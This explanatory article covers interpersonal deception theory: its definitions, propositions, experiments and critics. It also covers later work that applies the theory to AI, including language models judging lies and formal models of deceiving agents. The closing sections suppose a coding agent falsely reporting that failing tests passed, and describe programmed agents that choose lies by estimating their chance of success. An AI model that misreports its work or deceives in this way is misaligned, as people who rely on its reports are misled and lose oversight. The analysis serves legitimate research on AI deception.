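# Interpersonal deception theory and deception between people and AI systems

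## What interpersonal deception theory says

Interpersonal deception theory (IDT) explains how people deceive each other in conversation. David Buller and Judee Burgoon, who both taught communication at the University of Arizona, developed it there and published the full statement in 1996. They treat deception as an exchange between a sender, who may be deceiving, and a receiver. Each watches the other and adjusts during the conversation, so an unconvincing lie may become believable and an honest answer may come to look like a lie. Most research using the theory concerns people, face to face or online. Since 2019, researchers have also drawn on it to define and measure deception by AI systems.

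### What the theory reacted against

Until the late 1980s, few experiments on lying let the liar talk to the person judging the lie. Burgoon and Buller's 1994 paper *Interpersonal Deception*, which already tested parts of the theory, described the usual designs. In some, senders acted out a lie while an observer watched. In others, researchers drew people into an unethical act and then filmed them under questioning, or had them record true and false statements on videotape for strangers to judge later. Even when two people did meet, the receiver often read from a fixed list of questions, and the sender could often answer with only a word or two.

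Burgoon and Buller doubted that results from such studies carry over to ordinary conversation. Someone lying to a camera only has to produce a message, while someone lying to a partner must also listen, take turns, maintain the relationship and hide any unease, all at the same time. But a liar in conversation can also use the partner's face and replies to judge whether the partner believes the story. Studies of recorded liars could therefore make lying look easier or harder than it is in conversation.

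The theory also responded to an influential 1981 account by the psychologist Miron Zuckerman and colleagues of why liars give themselves away. Walczyk, Igou and colleagues (2013), in *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars*, summarise the account's four factors: general arousal, emotions such as anxiety and guilt, mental effort, and an attempt to control words and body to seem honest. Each can produce leakage, meaning unintended behaviour that may give a deceiver away. Even the attempt at control can do this, because too much control can make a person look stiff or rehearsed. In their review of the evidence, Zuckerman's group found that the most reliable signs were fidgeting hands, increased blinking, widened pupils, a higher-pitched voice, speech errors and hesitations, and mismatches between words and manner.

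Buller and Burgoon kept leakage in their theory, but complained that researchers had concentrated on what happens to liars involuntarily and neglected what liars do on purpose. They also thought that a sender's goals, motives and mental abilities were necessary but not sufficient to explain how a deceptive conversation goes, because the receiver's behavior shapes it too. They suggested thinking of the conversation as a game of "moves and countermoves".

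### The definition of deception

According to the 1996 paper, deception occurs when people control what their messages contain in order "to convey a meaning that departs from the truth as they know it" (quoted in *Disharmony and Matchless*, Wagner's 2011 master's thesis on online dating). The standard is therefore what the sender believes. Passing on the wrong train time in good faith is not deception, but someone who gives the right time while believing it to be wrong, hoping the other person will miss the train, meets the definition.

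The sender must also be acting deliberately. Burgoon and Buller's 1994 paper opens by calling deception "a deliberate act", and Raffan, Mann and Savelsbergh (2024), in *Expertise and Deceptive Movements in Sport*, rely on this when they apply the theory to athletes. In their example, a penalty taker loses balance, which makes the goalkeeper expect a kick to the wrong side. The kicker did not intend to mislead the goalkeeper, so under the theory this is an honest mistake. Deception therefore requires a sender who has a view of what is true, knows that the message will mislead and shapes it accordingly. Most people would accept that a human liar meets these conditions, but whether an AI system does is contentious.

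Buller and Burgoon's 1996 definition does not require deception to succeed or cause harm. It describes only what the sender does, so a lie that nobody believes still counts. Placks (2003), in *Interpersonal deceit and lie-detection using computer-mediated communication*, adopts a definition by the psychologist Aldert Vrij that explicitly includes unsuccessful attempts. In 1994 Burgoon and Buller had written that the deceiver acts to put the receiver "at a disadvantage", but the 1996 definition has no such clause. The broader wording suits the theory better, because its propositions also cover people who deceive for someone else's benefit.

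### Three kinds of deceptive message

Buller and Burgoon asked research participants to imagine this situation. A student has been dating Pat for nearly three years. Pat goes to college upstate, and the two have agreed they may see other people, although Pat is jealous and possessive. One Saturday a friend gives a party for couples only. Pat cannot come, so the student takes a classmate the student has long found attractive. On Sunday afternoon Pat makes a surprise visit, mentions phoning all Saturday evening, and asks what the student was doing.

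If the student claims to have been at the library preparing for an exam, that is falsification, which means saying something the sender believes to be false. If the student truthfully mentions going to a party at a friend's apartment but leaves out the fact that Pat would most want to know, that is concealment, which means omitting relevant facts to mislead the receiver. An answer like "went out for a while" is equivocation, which means misleading the receiver by being vague, indirect or evasive. Burgoon and Buller cite an argument by Janet Bavelas and colleagues that equivocation is so common because it lets the speaker avoid telling an unpleasant truth without the guilt, arousal and risk of exposure that come with a complete fabrication.

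The boundaries are not sharp, because all three answers hide the classmate and so involve some concealment. The party answer differs from the vague one in giving Pat a definite and true but incomplete account, rather than hardly any account. Placks notes a similar difficulty with the older division of lies into those that state falsehoods and those that omit truths, which helps little when a statement does both.

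Placks reports that the psychologist Paul Ekman had used the names falsification and concealment for two main forms of deceit before Buller and Burgoon did. Researchers who study AI systems have found the theory's three categories convenient because they can sort messages into them without accepting Buller and Burgoon's claims about how senders and receivers influence each other.

### Strategic behaviour and leakage

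Within the theory the three kinds of message belong to something larger, which Buller and Burgoon call strategic behaviour: whatever a sender does deliberately to make the deception work. It has three parts. A sender manages information by choosing what to assert, omit or blur, and falsification, concealment and equivocation are all ways of doing so. A sender manages conduct by suppressing mannerisms that might look suspicious, or by talking less and withdrawing a little so as to invite fewer questions. And a sender manages image by keeping up a friendly and composed appearance. (In 1994 Burgoon and Buller had named this third part "defensive maneuvers".)

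Leakage is nonstrategic behaviour. Burgoon and Buller group it into signs of arousal or nervousness, signs of unpleasant emotion, and poor performance as a communicator, such as stumbling or stiffness. Walczyk and colleagues explain how strategic behaviour can lead to leakage. A deceiver has to invent a plausible message, look honest while delivering it and monitor the receiver's reactions. When a deceiver has to do too many of these tasks at once, some behaviour goes unmonitored and leakage appears in it.

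According to Wagner, Buller and Burgoon identify three components of a deceptive message: the central claim, ancillary messages that support it or protect the sender if the deception is discovered, and inadvertent behaviour, or leakage. If a student claims to have been at the library, waves towards a pile of lecture notes and swallows hard, the claim is the central message, the gesture is ancillary and the swallow is leakage.

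Real behaviour is harder to sort this way than the scheme suggests. A student who goes quiet may be withdrawing on purpose to head off further questions, or may be overloaded. Burgoon and Buller accept that conduct management and leakage can both make a person visibly less involved in the conversation. They add that Pat might take the withdrawal for dominance or lack of interest and never think of deceit. To tell whether the behaviour was strategic, an observer also needs some evidence of what the sender was trying to do.

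### The propositions: what each party brings

Buller and Burgoon set out their predictions as numbered propositions. Summaries of the theory give the number as either 18 or 21. The list Wagner reproduces has 18, and the seventh and thirteenth each have two sub-propositions. Including the sub-propositions would bring the total to 22, or to 20 if they replaced the two propositions they belong to. Neither total is 21, so 18 is the better figure.

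According to the first two propositions, what the parties think and do varies with the context and with their relationship. The context includes, in particular, how many social cues it offers, how close and engaged the two feel, how demanding the conversation is and how spontaneous it is. The relationship covers how well they know each other and whether they like each other. Much of the rest of the theory depends on interactivity, the degree to which the parties can respond to each other as they communicate. The conversation with Pat at the door is about as interactive as communication gets. If Pat had sent a text message on Sunday morning instead, the student could have taken an hour to reply, and Pat could not have seen the student's face or heard their voice.

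Both parties come to an exchange expecting more honesty when the context is more interactive and the relationship more positive (proposition 5). A deceiver's initial fear of detection, and the strategic effort that goes with it, are "inversely related" to those expectations (proposition 6). Wagner's commentary reverses this relationship, on the ground that a breach of trust does more harm when there is more trust to lose. That reasoning is sensible, but it contradicts the proposition's wording. In Buller and Burgoon's version, a student who can count on Pat's trust worries less about being caught and so puts less effort into the lie.

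Familiarity has the opposite effect. The better the receiver knows the sender, the more the deceiver fears detection, works at the deception and leaks signs of it (proposition 8). After three years Pat knows the student's habits, friends and usual way of speaking, and could notice anything that doesn't fit. Close relationships, where people have most to hide, usually bring both trust and familiarity, so the two propositions predict opposite effects there. The theory gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so it does not settle whether the student should be more nervous with Pat than with a stranger.

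The remaining propositions in this group concern goals and skill. Goals and motives affect how much strategic behaviour and leakage a sender shows (proposition 7), and people who deceive for their own gain should show more of both than people who deceive for other reasons. Wagner quotes Buller and Burgoon's explanation that self-interested liars try harder to avoid an angry reaction and also feel more discomfort at breaking a moral rule. The propositions contain no rule for mixed motives, such as those of the student, who wants to escape a quarrel but may also want to spare Pat's feelings. Receivers have goals too, and Pat will open the conversation differently if the visit is meant as a pleasant surprise than if it is meant to check on the student. Skilled communicators should seem more truthful than clumsy ones because they manage their behaviour better and leak less (proposition 9).

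### The opening moves

According to Proposition 3, deceivers at first engage in more strategic management of information, conduct and image than truth tellers do. They also show more arousal, more negative or flattened emotion, less involvement and poorer performance. The comparison with truth tellers is essential because an honest person may also stumble when a jealous partner confronts them without warning.

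Proposition 4, the one closest to the theory's central idea, covers what happens afterwards. It predicts that, as time passes, deceivers will show more strategic behaviour and less leakage in interactive contexts than in non-interactive ones, because conversation lets them see how the other person responds and correct what isn't working. The student may blurt out the library story with a tight voice and then, seeing Pat nod, relax, add a detail about the exam and ask how the drive was. Testing the proposition requires an interactive setting, a non-interactive one for comparison, and measurements at more than one moment. A count of false or evasive messages would not be evidence for or against it.

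Propositions 10 and 11 concern the receiver and rely on truth bias, the tendency to judge messages honest whether or not they are. Buller and Burgoon expect this bias to be stronger between people who like each other. They predict that receivers will find a sender more credible when the receivers' truth bias is strong, the context is interactive and the sender is skilled, and less credible when the sender departs from expected patterns of communication. They expect the conditions that raise credibility to lower detection accuracy, the share of true and false messages that the receiver classifies correctly. Accuracy should rise with the receiver's knowledge of the sender, the receiver's skill at reading people, and the sender's departures from the expected pattern.

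A close relationship can make deception either harder or easier to detect. In a passage that Wagner quotes, Buller and Burgoon acknowledge that fondness may lead receivers to overlook or explain away the evidence, while shared history gives them a baseline against which to compare what they hear. McGraw Hill's *Theory Abstracts*, a textbook companion, states that receivers usually miss the signs because of a strong truth bias. Truth bias does not always reduce accuracy, however, because a receiver who believes everything classifies every true message correctly and does badly only when many messages are false.

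### Suspicion and the sender's response

Truth bias can give way to suspicion, which Buller and Burgoon define as a belief, held without sufficient proof, that someone's words or actions "may be duplicitous". Suspicion falls between trust and certainty, and a receiver may feel it towards an honest sender as easily as towards a liar.

Suppose the student gave the library answer, and Pat replies that the library closes at six on Saturdays. Receivers show suspicion through a mixture of strategic and nonstrategic behaviour (proposition 12). Pat's remark may be a deliberate test, while a cooler tone may be unplanned. Pat could also have kept the doubt private and gone on listening. According to proposition 13, "Senders perceive suspicion when it is present." They should notice it especially when the receiver behaves unexpectedly, or signals disbelief, uncertainty or a wish to know more. *Interpersonal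 Deception*, a 1995 experiment with friends and strangers by Burgoon, Buller and colleagues, reported that participants did perceive suspicion when it was present, although other results are mixed.

Under proposition 14, suspicion, whether real or imagined by the sender, increases both the sender's strategic behaviour and leakage. The student might revise the story, explaining that the library did close and that a group moved to someone's apartment to study. The student might also hold Pat's gaze, speak in a steady voice and say how good it is that Pat came. Meanwhile, the added strain may cause a stumble or a higher pitch. Because the student's performance can improve in some ways and worsen in others, the proposition does not determine whether the student will look more or less honest after the question than before it.

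Honest senders react to suspicion too. If the student really had spent the evening in the library, they could still have become irritated, explained too much and sounded strained when Pat challenged them. Burgoon and Buller observe that a receiver who shows disbelief can be as responsible as the sender for changes in the sender's behaviour. Someone who probes for the truth may therefore create the signs of deception they are looking for.

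The next two propositions describe how the exchange develops. Displays of deception and of suspicion both change over time (proposition 15), so behaviour in the first minute may be a poor guide to behaviour in the tenth. The parties adapt to each other predominantly through reciprocity (proposition 16), which means answering a kind of behaviour with more of the same. If Pat turns curt, the student will tend to turn curt; if the student stays warm, Pat may soften. The theory has to allow for exceptions, because Buller and two colleagues had suggested in 1991 that deceivers under suspicion try to become more pleasant and involved. A deceiver who answers a cold question with extra charm is doing the opposite of reciprocating.

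### How each party judges the outcome

The last two propositions concern what the sender and receiver believe after the conversation. According to proposition 17, the receiver's accuracy, bias and final view of the sender's credibility depend on the receiver's remaining suspicion or truth bias, the receiver's skill at reading people, and the sender's behavior in the closing stage. The closing stage matters because, if deceivers improve with feedback as the earlier propositions claim, they perform best just as the receiver forms a last impression.

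Whether senders believe they have succeeded depends on how much suspicion they still perceive and on the receiver's final behaviour (proposition 18), not directly on what the receiver thinks. If Pat smiles and drops the subject, the student will think the library story worked, even if Pat has decided to ask the friend who gave the party. In *Deceptive realities*, Burgoon, Buller and colleagues use the theory to examine why senders, receivers and outside observers view the same deceptive conversation differently.

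## Experiments with people and the case against the theory

### Suspicion in an interview

In 1995 Burgoon and Buller, with Leesa Dillman and Joseph Walther, tested the claim that senders and receivers influence each other. They paired participants for interviews, half with a friend and half with a stranger. Some interviewees lied and others told the truth. The researchers made some interviewers moderately suspicious and others highly suspicious, and gave the rest no reason for doubt.

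Interviewees noticed when interviewers were suspicious, and interviewers noticed deceit. This does not necessarily mean that the interviewers were good at catching liars, because they could rate liars as slightly less honest on average and still misjudge many individuals. The interviewers' suspicion showed in their nonverbal behaviour, but moderately suspicious interviewers behaved differently from highly suspicious ones, so interviewees had no single suspicious manner to look out for. Suspicion also changed how the interviewees behaved, and some of the behaviours differed between friends and strangers.

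These results fit the propositions that receivers reveal their suspicion and that senders notice it and respond. The response may not help the sender, since a liar who notices doubt and becomes stiff may make things worse. Researchers argued for more than a decade about whether responding helps, mostly in connection with probing.

### The dispute over probing

Probing means questioning people about the truth of what they have said, or asking them to say more. Police officers and lawyers rely on it. *The Effect of Probing on Deceivers and Truthtellers*, published by Buller, Comstock and colleagues in 1989, analysed 148 interactions and found that probing did not improve detection. Receivers who probed were more likely to believe the sender, whether or not the sender was lying. Buller, Krystyna Strzyzewski and Jamie Comstock found the same in 1991. The correlation between probing and judgments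 of honesty was 0.22 in the earlier experiment and 0.57 in the later one, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Buller's group explained this by adaptation. A probing question suggests to the sender that the receiver may be suspicious, the sender starts to look more honest, and the receiver believes the improved performance. If this is right, asking questions helps liars, a result that only a theory about both parties would predict.

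The 1991 experiment tested the first two steps, with mixed results. Senders perceived more suspicion when the probes were more sceptical, but whether the receiver probed at all had no significant effect on how much suspicion they perceived. Senders who perceived suspicion behaved differently in six ways, such as gesturing and laughing less and taking longer to answer. However, all six correlations were below 0.2, and answering slowly is unlikely to make a sender look honest.

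Timothy Levine and Steven McCornack, then both at Michigan State University, objected to the adaptation account in 1996. Their 2001 paper, *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect*, restated the objection and added new experiments. They argued that adaptation can fool receivers only if senders change the behaviours that receivers use to judge honesty. Zuckerman's 1981 review had identified six of these: gaze, posture shifts, delay before answering, speech errors, hesitations and vocal pitch. A sender who adapts successfully should therefore hold the receiver's gaze for longer, keep still, and answer quickly and fluently in a lower voice. Across the published experiments, they counted nine changes in these behaviours after probing, six of them in the direction that makes people look deceptive. They judged that only one of five studies, a simulated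 police interview that Vrij published in 1995, fitted the adaptation account.

Buller, Stiff and Burgoon (1996), in *Behavioral adaptation in deceptive transactions fact or fiction*, replied to the original objection and maintained that adaptation was the most plausible explanation. Levine and McCornack (2001) went beyond the exchange by holding the sender's behaviour constant. They filmed students explaining their answers to a four-item attitude questionnaire. An assistant had changed two of each student's answers, and the researchers told the students to present the changed answers as their own, so they lied on those two items. After each answer the interviewer neutrally asked for a little more explanation. The researchers then edited the soundtrack but kept the same footage of the student. In one version they replaced the neutral request with a challenge ("I don't think you really circled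 that"), in another they made it supportive, and in a third they removed it.

The 337 people who watched the tapes still judged probed students to be more honest than unprobed ones. Adaptation by the students cannot explain this, because they had not adapted to anything that differed between the tapes. Levine and McCornack also could not explain it by greater confidence among viewers who had seen the student questioned. Two further experiments tested whether people use a mental shortcut, treating the fact that someone was questioned as a reason to believe the answer. The first gave ambiguous results, and the second supported the idea.

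The experiment shows that receivers can become more trusting after a probe even when the sender does nothing to cause it. Senders may still adapt, and in a live conversation their adaptation could add to the effect. But the probing results had been among the best evidence that adaptation makes liars more credible, and they no longer support that conclusion. The experiment does not affect the more modest claim that suspicion changes what senders do.

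### Conversation compared with monologue

In 2001 Burgoon, Buller and Floyd, in *Does Participation Affect Deception Success?*, compared deception in conversation with deception in monologue. They recruited 64 students and paired each with another person. Half of the students brought a friend of the same sex, and the researchers paired the others with a stranger. One member of each pair, the sender, talked about four topics, such as a recent mistake or the most unpleasant job they had ever done. A discreet mark on the topic cards told the sender to be truthful on two topics and deceptive on the other two. Senders could choose to deceive by falsification, concealment or equivocation. In half of the pairs the two people discussed each topic together, and in the other half the receiver listened in silence while the sender spoke.

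Conversation helped deceivers seem as clear, complete, direct and fluent as truthful senders. Receivers rated senders on these qualities on a seven-point scale. In monologues, the average rating fell from 5.03 for truthful answers to 4.57 for deceptive ones, but in conversations it barely changed (5.27 and 5.26). In both formats, senders thought they did worse when deceiving. People in conversation seem to have felt the strain of lying without their partners noticing.

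The evidence on detection is weaker. Receivers rated the truthfulness of each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers measured accuracy by how far this rating was from the sender's own. Receivers were less accurate about deception in conversations than in monologues, as the theory predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Burgoon and her colleagues had also predicted that detection would get worse as a deceptive conversation went on, but they called their results on this equivocal. The comparison is complicated because senders in conversations may have told milder lies. By their own ratings, their truthful and deceptive answers differed by 6.05 points, compared with 7.65 in monologues, although this difference was not statistically significant either. Friends were neither better nor worse than strangers at detecting deceit.

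The experiment supports the theory's claims about performance better than its claims about detection. According to the paper's abstract, conversation led to less accurate detection, but that is a stronger claim than a near-significant result justifies.

### Objections to the theory itself

Other critics accepted that deception is interactive but doubted that Buller and Burgoon had produced a theory of it. Bella DePaulo, Matthew Ansfield and Kathy Bell (1996) praised the propositions as a thorough description of how a deceptive conversation unfolds. But they complained that "no central explanatory mechanism is ever described" and that the propositions lacked the connections and predictive power of a unified theory.

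Buller and Burgoon replied that they had intended a broad account of deception as communication, with several causes rather than a single mechanism. This is reasonable, since conversation involves motives, emotions, memory and social habit, and no one of these has to explain everything. But the objection still holds in part, because a theory with several causes has to specify which of them prevails in which circumstances. Proposition 14, for instance, fits both a sender who becomes smoother under suspicion and one whose performance breaks down. Without some rule about the balance between strategic behaviour and leakage, it is difficult to say what observation of a single sender would count against the proposition.

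DePaulo and her co-authors also argued that the theory confused "interactive" with "interpersonal" communication. By their definition, communication is interactive if people can respond to each other, and interpersonal if they predict each other's behaviour from what they know about each other as individuals. A phone call from a stranger selling insurance is interactive but barely interpersonal, while a letter between old friends is interpersonal but barely interactive. James Stiff raised the same problem in a separate 1996 comment, though he did not oppose the whole programme. He and Gerald Miller had proposed the adaptation account of probing in 1986, and he had helped Buller and Burgoon defend it against Levine and McCornack.

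This second objection is now much weaker. Burgoon and colleagues later defined interactivity by properties such as whether each person's remarks depend on the other's, whether both take part, and whether they communicate in real time. None of these requires the parties to know each other. They also compared friends and strangers in both conversation and monologue to separate the effect of the relationship from that of the format. Strangers matched each other's posture and gestures more in conversation than in monologue, but the format made almost no difference for friends.

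McCornack made a broader criticism in 1997, writing that after nearly 25 years of research the field still had no viable theory of deceptive communication. He found IDT deficient, but he was equally critical of his own information manipulation theory, which treats deceptive messages as hidden violations of conversational norms. He said it was not really a theory because it made no testable predictions. IDT meets that standard at least partly, since the experiments on interactivity could have contradicted it, and some of the results did.

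### Weak cues and what they mean for leakage

*Cues to deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) poses an empirical problem for leakage. It combined 1,338 estimates of how 158 possible cues differ between liars and truth tellers, and found that many of the behaviours had no discernible link with lying, or only a weak one. On average, however, liars were less forthcoming and more tense, told less compelling stories and made a worse impression. Their accounts also contained fewer of the small imperfections and unusual details found in ordinary truthful accounts. The cues were stronger when people were motivated to succeed, especially when their identity was at stake rather than money.

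The extra tension would be expected if leakage exists, and the shortage of small imperfections suggests that the speaker is managing information. But weak average differences give a receiver little help in judging one person on one occasion. According to Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, researchers largely abandoned Zuckerman's four-factor account after the 2003 analysis, and specialists in a recent survey had a low opinion of leakage as a guide to lying.

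Defenders of IDT can reply that average differences should be small if deceivers suppress leakage, and do so better as a conversation proceeds. Cues may also depend on the kind of deception. In *Interpersonal Deception VII*, Buller, Burgoon and colleagues (1994) reported that participants rated equivocation as the briefest, vaguest and most hesitant of the three kinds of message, and falsification as the least so. Senders were best at suppressing physical activity when they equivocated and worst when they falsified. Averaging over all three kinds could hide such differences.

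The reply is reasonable, but if visible nerves count as leakage and their absence counts as successful control, both outcomes fit the theory. Researchers can avoid this problem only by predicting in advance when control should succeed, as Burgoon, Buller and Floyd did when they compared conversation with monologue.

### Truth-default theory and the share of lies

Levine's truth-default theory, published in 2014, is a rival account that depends much less on how senders behave. It holds that people presume others are honest unless something prompts them to think otherwise. This presumption makes communication efficient and is usually correct, because most messages are honest, but it leaves people open to the occasional lie. Truth bias is one influence among many in IDT but the starting point of Levine's theory. Levine also holds that people catch lies mainly through evidence and confessions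 rather than by watching the speaker.

If people believe most of what they hear, their accuracy depends on how much of it is true. Hee Sun Park and Levine expressed this as a formula:

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

A receiver who correctly classifies 70% of true messages and 40% of lies has an overall accuracy of 55% when half the messages are true (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40%) and 67% when 90% are true (0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40%). Accuracy is higher in the second case because more of the messages are true, and a trusting person usually gets those right. The receiver's ability to tell truths from lies is the same. At these rates, accuracy rises by three percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of true messages. Accuracy in an experiment where half the messages are lies is therefore a poor guide to how often people are right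 in daily life, where lies are rarer.

In 2014 Levine and four colleagues, including Park, presented experiments meant to show that the Park-Levine probability model explains accuracy in interactive deception better than IDT does. Burgoon (2015) rejected the comparison in *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model*. She objected that the model describes accuracy without explaining it, and that the test was invalid because Levine's group had misrepresented IDT and misunderstood what makes deception interactive. She also argued that IDT could explain their results, and that receivers' judgments rise and fall with how deceptive the sender is being at the time.

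In a reply the same year, Park and Levine argued that interactive and non-interactive experiments lead to the same conclusions about truth bias and accuracy, and that "interactivity is not the all-important consideration as IDT claims".

Burgoon is right about the formula, which is arithmetic and holds for any judge and any set of messages, so no experiment could refute it. An experiment can test the added assumption that the two accuracy rates stay roughly the same when the share of lies or the setting changes. IDT implies that they do not, because a deceiver who can respond to the receiver should be harder to catch. The model and IDT could therefore both be correct, with IDT explaining the rates that go into the formula. But the evidence that responding to the receiver makes a deceiver harder to catch is thin, and the near-significant result from 2001 is not enough to overturn Park and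 Levine's general point. A lack of effect on accuracy would not refute IDT's claims about how the parties change each other's behaviour.

### Language models as judges under seven theories

In August 2026 Markowitz and Levine compared seven approaches to deception by having language models apply them to statements by people. The 700 statements came from five published collections: hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and two sets of interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. One of the cheating sets included the interviewer's side of the conversation. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each judged every statement true or deceptive.

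Four models each judged 700 statements using seven theories and two versions of the prompt, for a total of 39,200 judgments. The baseline version gave a theory's core principles. The other version added six passages that a search program had picked from key works on that theory. Overall accuracy was 54.6%, close to the usual result for people, and the extra passages made no difference to it. Accuracy was lowest under IDT, at 50.9%.

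The ranking is less informative than it looks because about 59% of the statements were true. The last column of the table uses the Park–Levine formula to calculate what each theory's accuracy would have been with equal numbers of truths and lies.

| Theory given to the models | Reported accuracy | Accuracy on truths | Accuracy on lies | Accuracy if half were lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details and complications (honest accounts are richer and messier) | 58.8% | 54.8% | 64.6% | 60% |
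| Truth-default theory | 57.9% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 51% |
| Verifiability approach (honest people give details that others could check) | 55.2% | 39.4% | 78.3% | 59% |
| Ekman's leakage approach | 53.2% | 57.6% | 46.9% | 52% |
| Four-factor theory | 53.2% | 59.7% | 43.8% | 52% |
| Information manipulation theory | 52.7% | 67.6% | 31.0% | 49% |
| Interpersonal deception theory | 50.9% | 58.3% | 40.1% | 49% |

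Truth-default theory scores seven points higher than IDT in the reported figures, but only about two points higher in a balanced sample. Most of the difference came from telling the models to believe people in a collection where most people were honest. Markowitz and Levine similarly conclude that the theories in general changed how readily the models called a statement true far more than how well they told truths from lies.

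Levine has an obvious interest in the comparison because one of the theories is his. But he took no part in building the theory-guided systems or in calculating and assessing the results, and the researchers asked the theorists to choose the source works where possible. The material was a greater disadvantage to IDT. The models had only text, while much of the theory concerns voices, faces and gestures. The conversations had also already finished, so the models could not question a speaker or show doubt, and no speaker could adjust to them.

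Under IDT, the baseline models correctly classified 43.3% of the interactive cheating interviews and 32.4% of the non-interactive ones. With the added passages, the figures were 42.2% and 28.8%. Markowitz and Levine take this as a sign that a theory does better on data that suit it. But the models were also more accurate on the interactive interviews under details and complications, by almost 19 points in the baseline version, so the difference may have more to do with the interviews than with IDT.

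Scores below 50% on both sets also do not mean that the judgments were worse than guesswork, because under IDT the models tended to judge the students deceptive, and most of the students were telling the truth. In the baseline version, the models recognised 75% of the lies in the interactive interviews but only 40.7% of the truths. In a balanced sample, that would give an accuracy of about 58%, compared with about 47% for the non-interactive interviews. The models therefore still did better on the interactive set after this correction, but that set contained 62 truthful interviews and only five deceptive ones.

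## Defining deception when the sender is an AI system

Buller and Burgoon's definition of deception depends on what the sender believes and intends. A coding agent, a language model set up to write and test software over a series of steps, might run ten tests, two of which fail, and report that all of them passed. The report is false, but that alone does not show that the agent had registered the failures or intended to mislead anyone. Researchers who want to call the report deceptive must either find evidence of the agent's knowledge and intent or choose a definition that does not require them.

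### Which parts of the theory need a mind

Several of the theory's propositions are also difficult to apply to AI systems because they involve the sender's mental states. Propositions 6 and 8 concern the deceiver's fear of detection, proposition 3 predicts arousal and unpleasant emotion, and proposition 18 covers senders' beliefs about their own success. The theory also attributes much leakage to mental effort. Applying any of these claims to a language model requires an argument that the model has something equivalent to the relevant state. Even hesitant wording would be poor evidence of strain, because the model learned to write from people, who hedge for many reasons.

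Other propositions require only two parties whose messages depend on each other. Burgoon and colleagues at first assumed that interactive deception differs from non-interactive deception, and later made this a testable proposition. A researcher can test it on a machine by having it converse in one condition and send a single message in the other. The claims that displays change over time (proposition 15) and that the parties tend to reciprocate (proposition 16) are also about behaviour. When the receiver is a person, the claims about truth bias and detection accuracy need hardly any change.

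A few propositions carry over only in part. "Senders perceive suspicion" can become the prediction that an agent's messages change when the receiver expresses doubt. Proposition 14 describes two responses to suspicion, strategic behaviour and leakage, but only strategic behaviour has an obvious counterpart in an agent that sends only text. An honest agent would also explain itself more when questioned, so the researcher has to show that the change in messages helps to keep the receiver misled.

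### A deceiver with built-in beliefs

One way to deal with intent is to build an agent whose beliefs and aims anyone can inspect. Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) built such agents in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, citing IDT as one of their two main sources. Each agent is a program that keeps explicit records of what it believes, desires and intends, and a theory of mind, which here means a record of what the other agent believes. Sarkadi and colleagues define deception as one agent's intention to make another believe something that the first believes to be false, in pursuit of a further goal.

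The deceiver is Donald and the interrogator is Ivan. Suppose Donald is selling a car and wants Ivan to conclude that it is reliable, which Donald believes to be false. Ivan thinks that a car with a new engine is reliable, and asks whether this one has a new engine. It does not. Donald simulates Ivan's reasoning for each possible answer and finds that only "yes" leads to the desired conclusion. Donald then estimates the chance of success:

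P(success) = P(α) × P(β) × P(γ)

Here α is Ivan's trust in Donald, β is Donald's skill at judging that trust, and γ is Donald's confidence in its understanding of Ivan's beliefs. In the paper's worked case the values are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, which give an estimate of about 0.26. A "reckless" Donald lies if the estimate is at least 0.25, and a "cautious" one only if it is at least 0.75. A "credulous" Ivan believes Donald's answers if trust is at least 0.25, while a "sceptical" Ivan requires 0.75 and otherwise believes the opposite of what Donald says.

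With these numbers, a reckless Donald claims that the engine is new, and a sceptical Ivan concludes that it is not. A cautious Donald admits that the engine is old, and the same Ivan concludes that it is new and the car reliable, so a true answer misleads him. Sarkadi and colleagues call this unintended deception and conclude that scepticism can harm the sceptic. But by their own definition it is not deception, because Donald had decided not to deceive. The result also depends on treating distrust as belief in the opposite. A merely suspicious buyer would be more likely to call a mechanic than to conclude that the engine is new because the seller said it was old.

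The model takes only two influences on deception from IDT, trust and communicative skill. The paper also mentions the theory's idea that mental load causes leakage, but the formula omits it. The way Donald selects information comes from a later version of information manipulation theory. Ivan asks one question, Donald answers it, and the exchange ends, so Donald cannot notice doubt and revise the story. The model therefore leaves out the mutual adjustment at the centre of IDT. In a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (edited by Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020), Sarkadi also lists deception detection among the things the model lacks.

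The programmers wrote Donald's desire to mislead Ivan into the program as an entry that a researcher can read, so his intent is not in doubt. Researchers can't establish a language model's intent this way because it has no such entry.

### Inferring belief and intention from behaviour

In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) keep belief and intention in the definition of deception but infer both from behaviour. A structural causal game is a diagram of chance events, the agents' decisions and their payoffs, with arrows showing which of these influence others. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knows the proposition is true and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. It intends to influence something if achieving that effect was the reason for its decision, meaning it would have decided differently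 had the effect already been guaranteed.

Writing B_S(φ) for "S believes φ", S deceives T about φ if:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision, D^T.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false: B_T(φ) and ¬φ.
3. S does not believe φ: ¬B_S(φ).

The main example is a war game. Army S is strong with probability 0.9. S knows whether it is strong, but army T does not. S gains 2 points if T does not attack and 1 point for doing what suits its strength, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. In one equilibrium, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 points by defending and would get only 1 by retreating, so it bluffs. T does not attack, just as it would not if it knew that S was strong, but it would attack if it knew that S was weak. All three conditions for deception are met whenever S is weak.

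The third condition holds because S defends regardless of its strength. By the same reasoning, a strong S does not "believe" that it is strong either, even though it can observe its strength. Belief in this sense describes what an agent's choices depend on, which is useful for machines but differs from the ordinary meaning.

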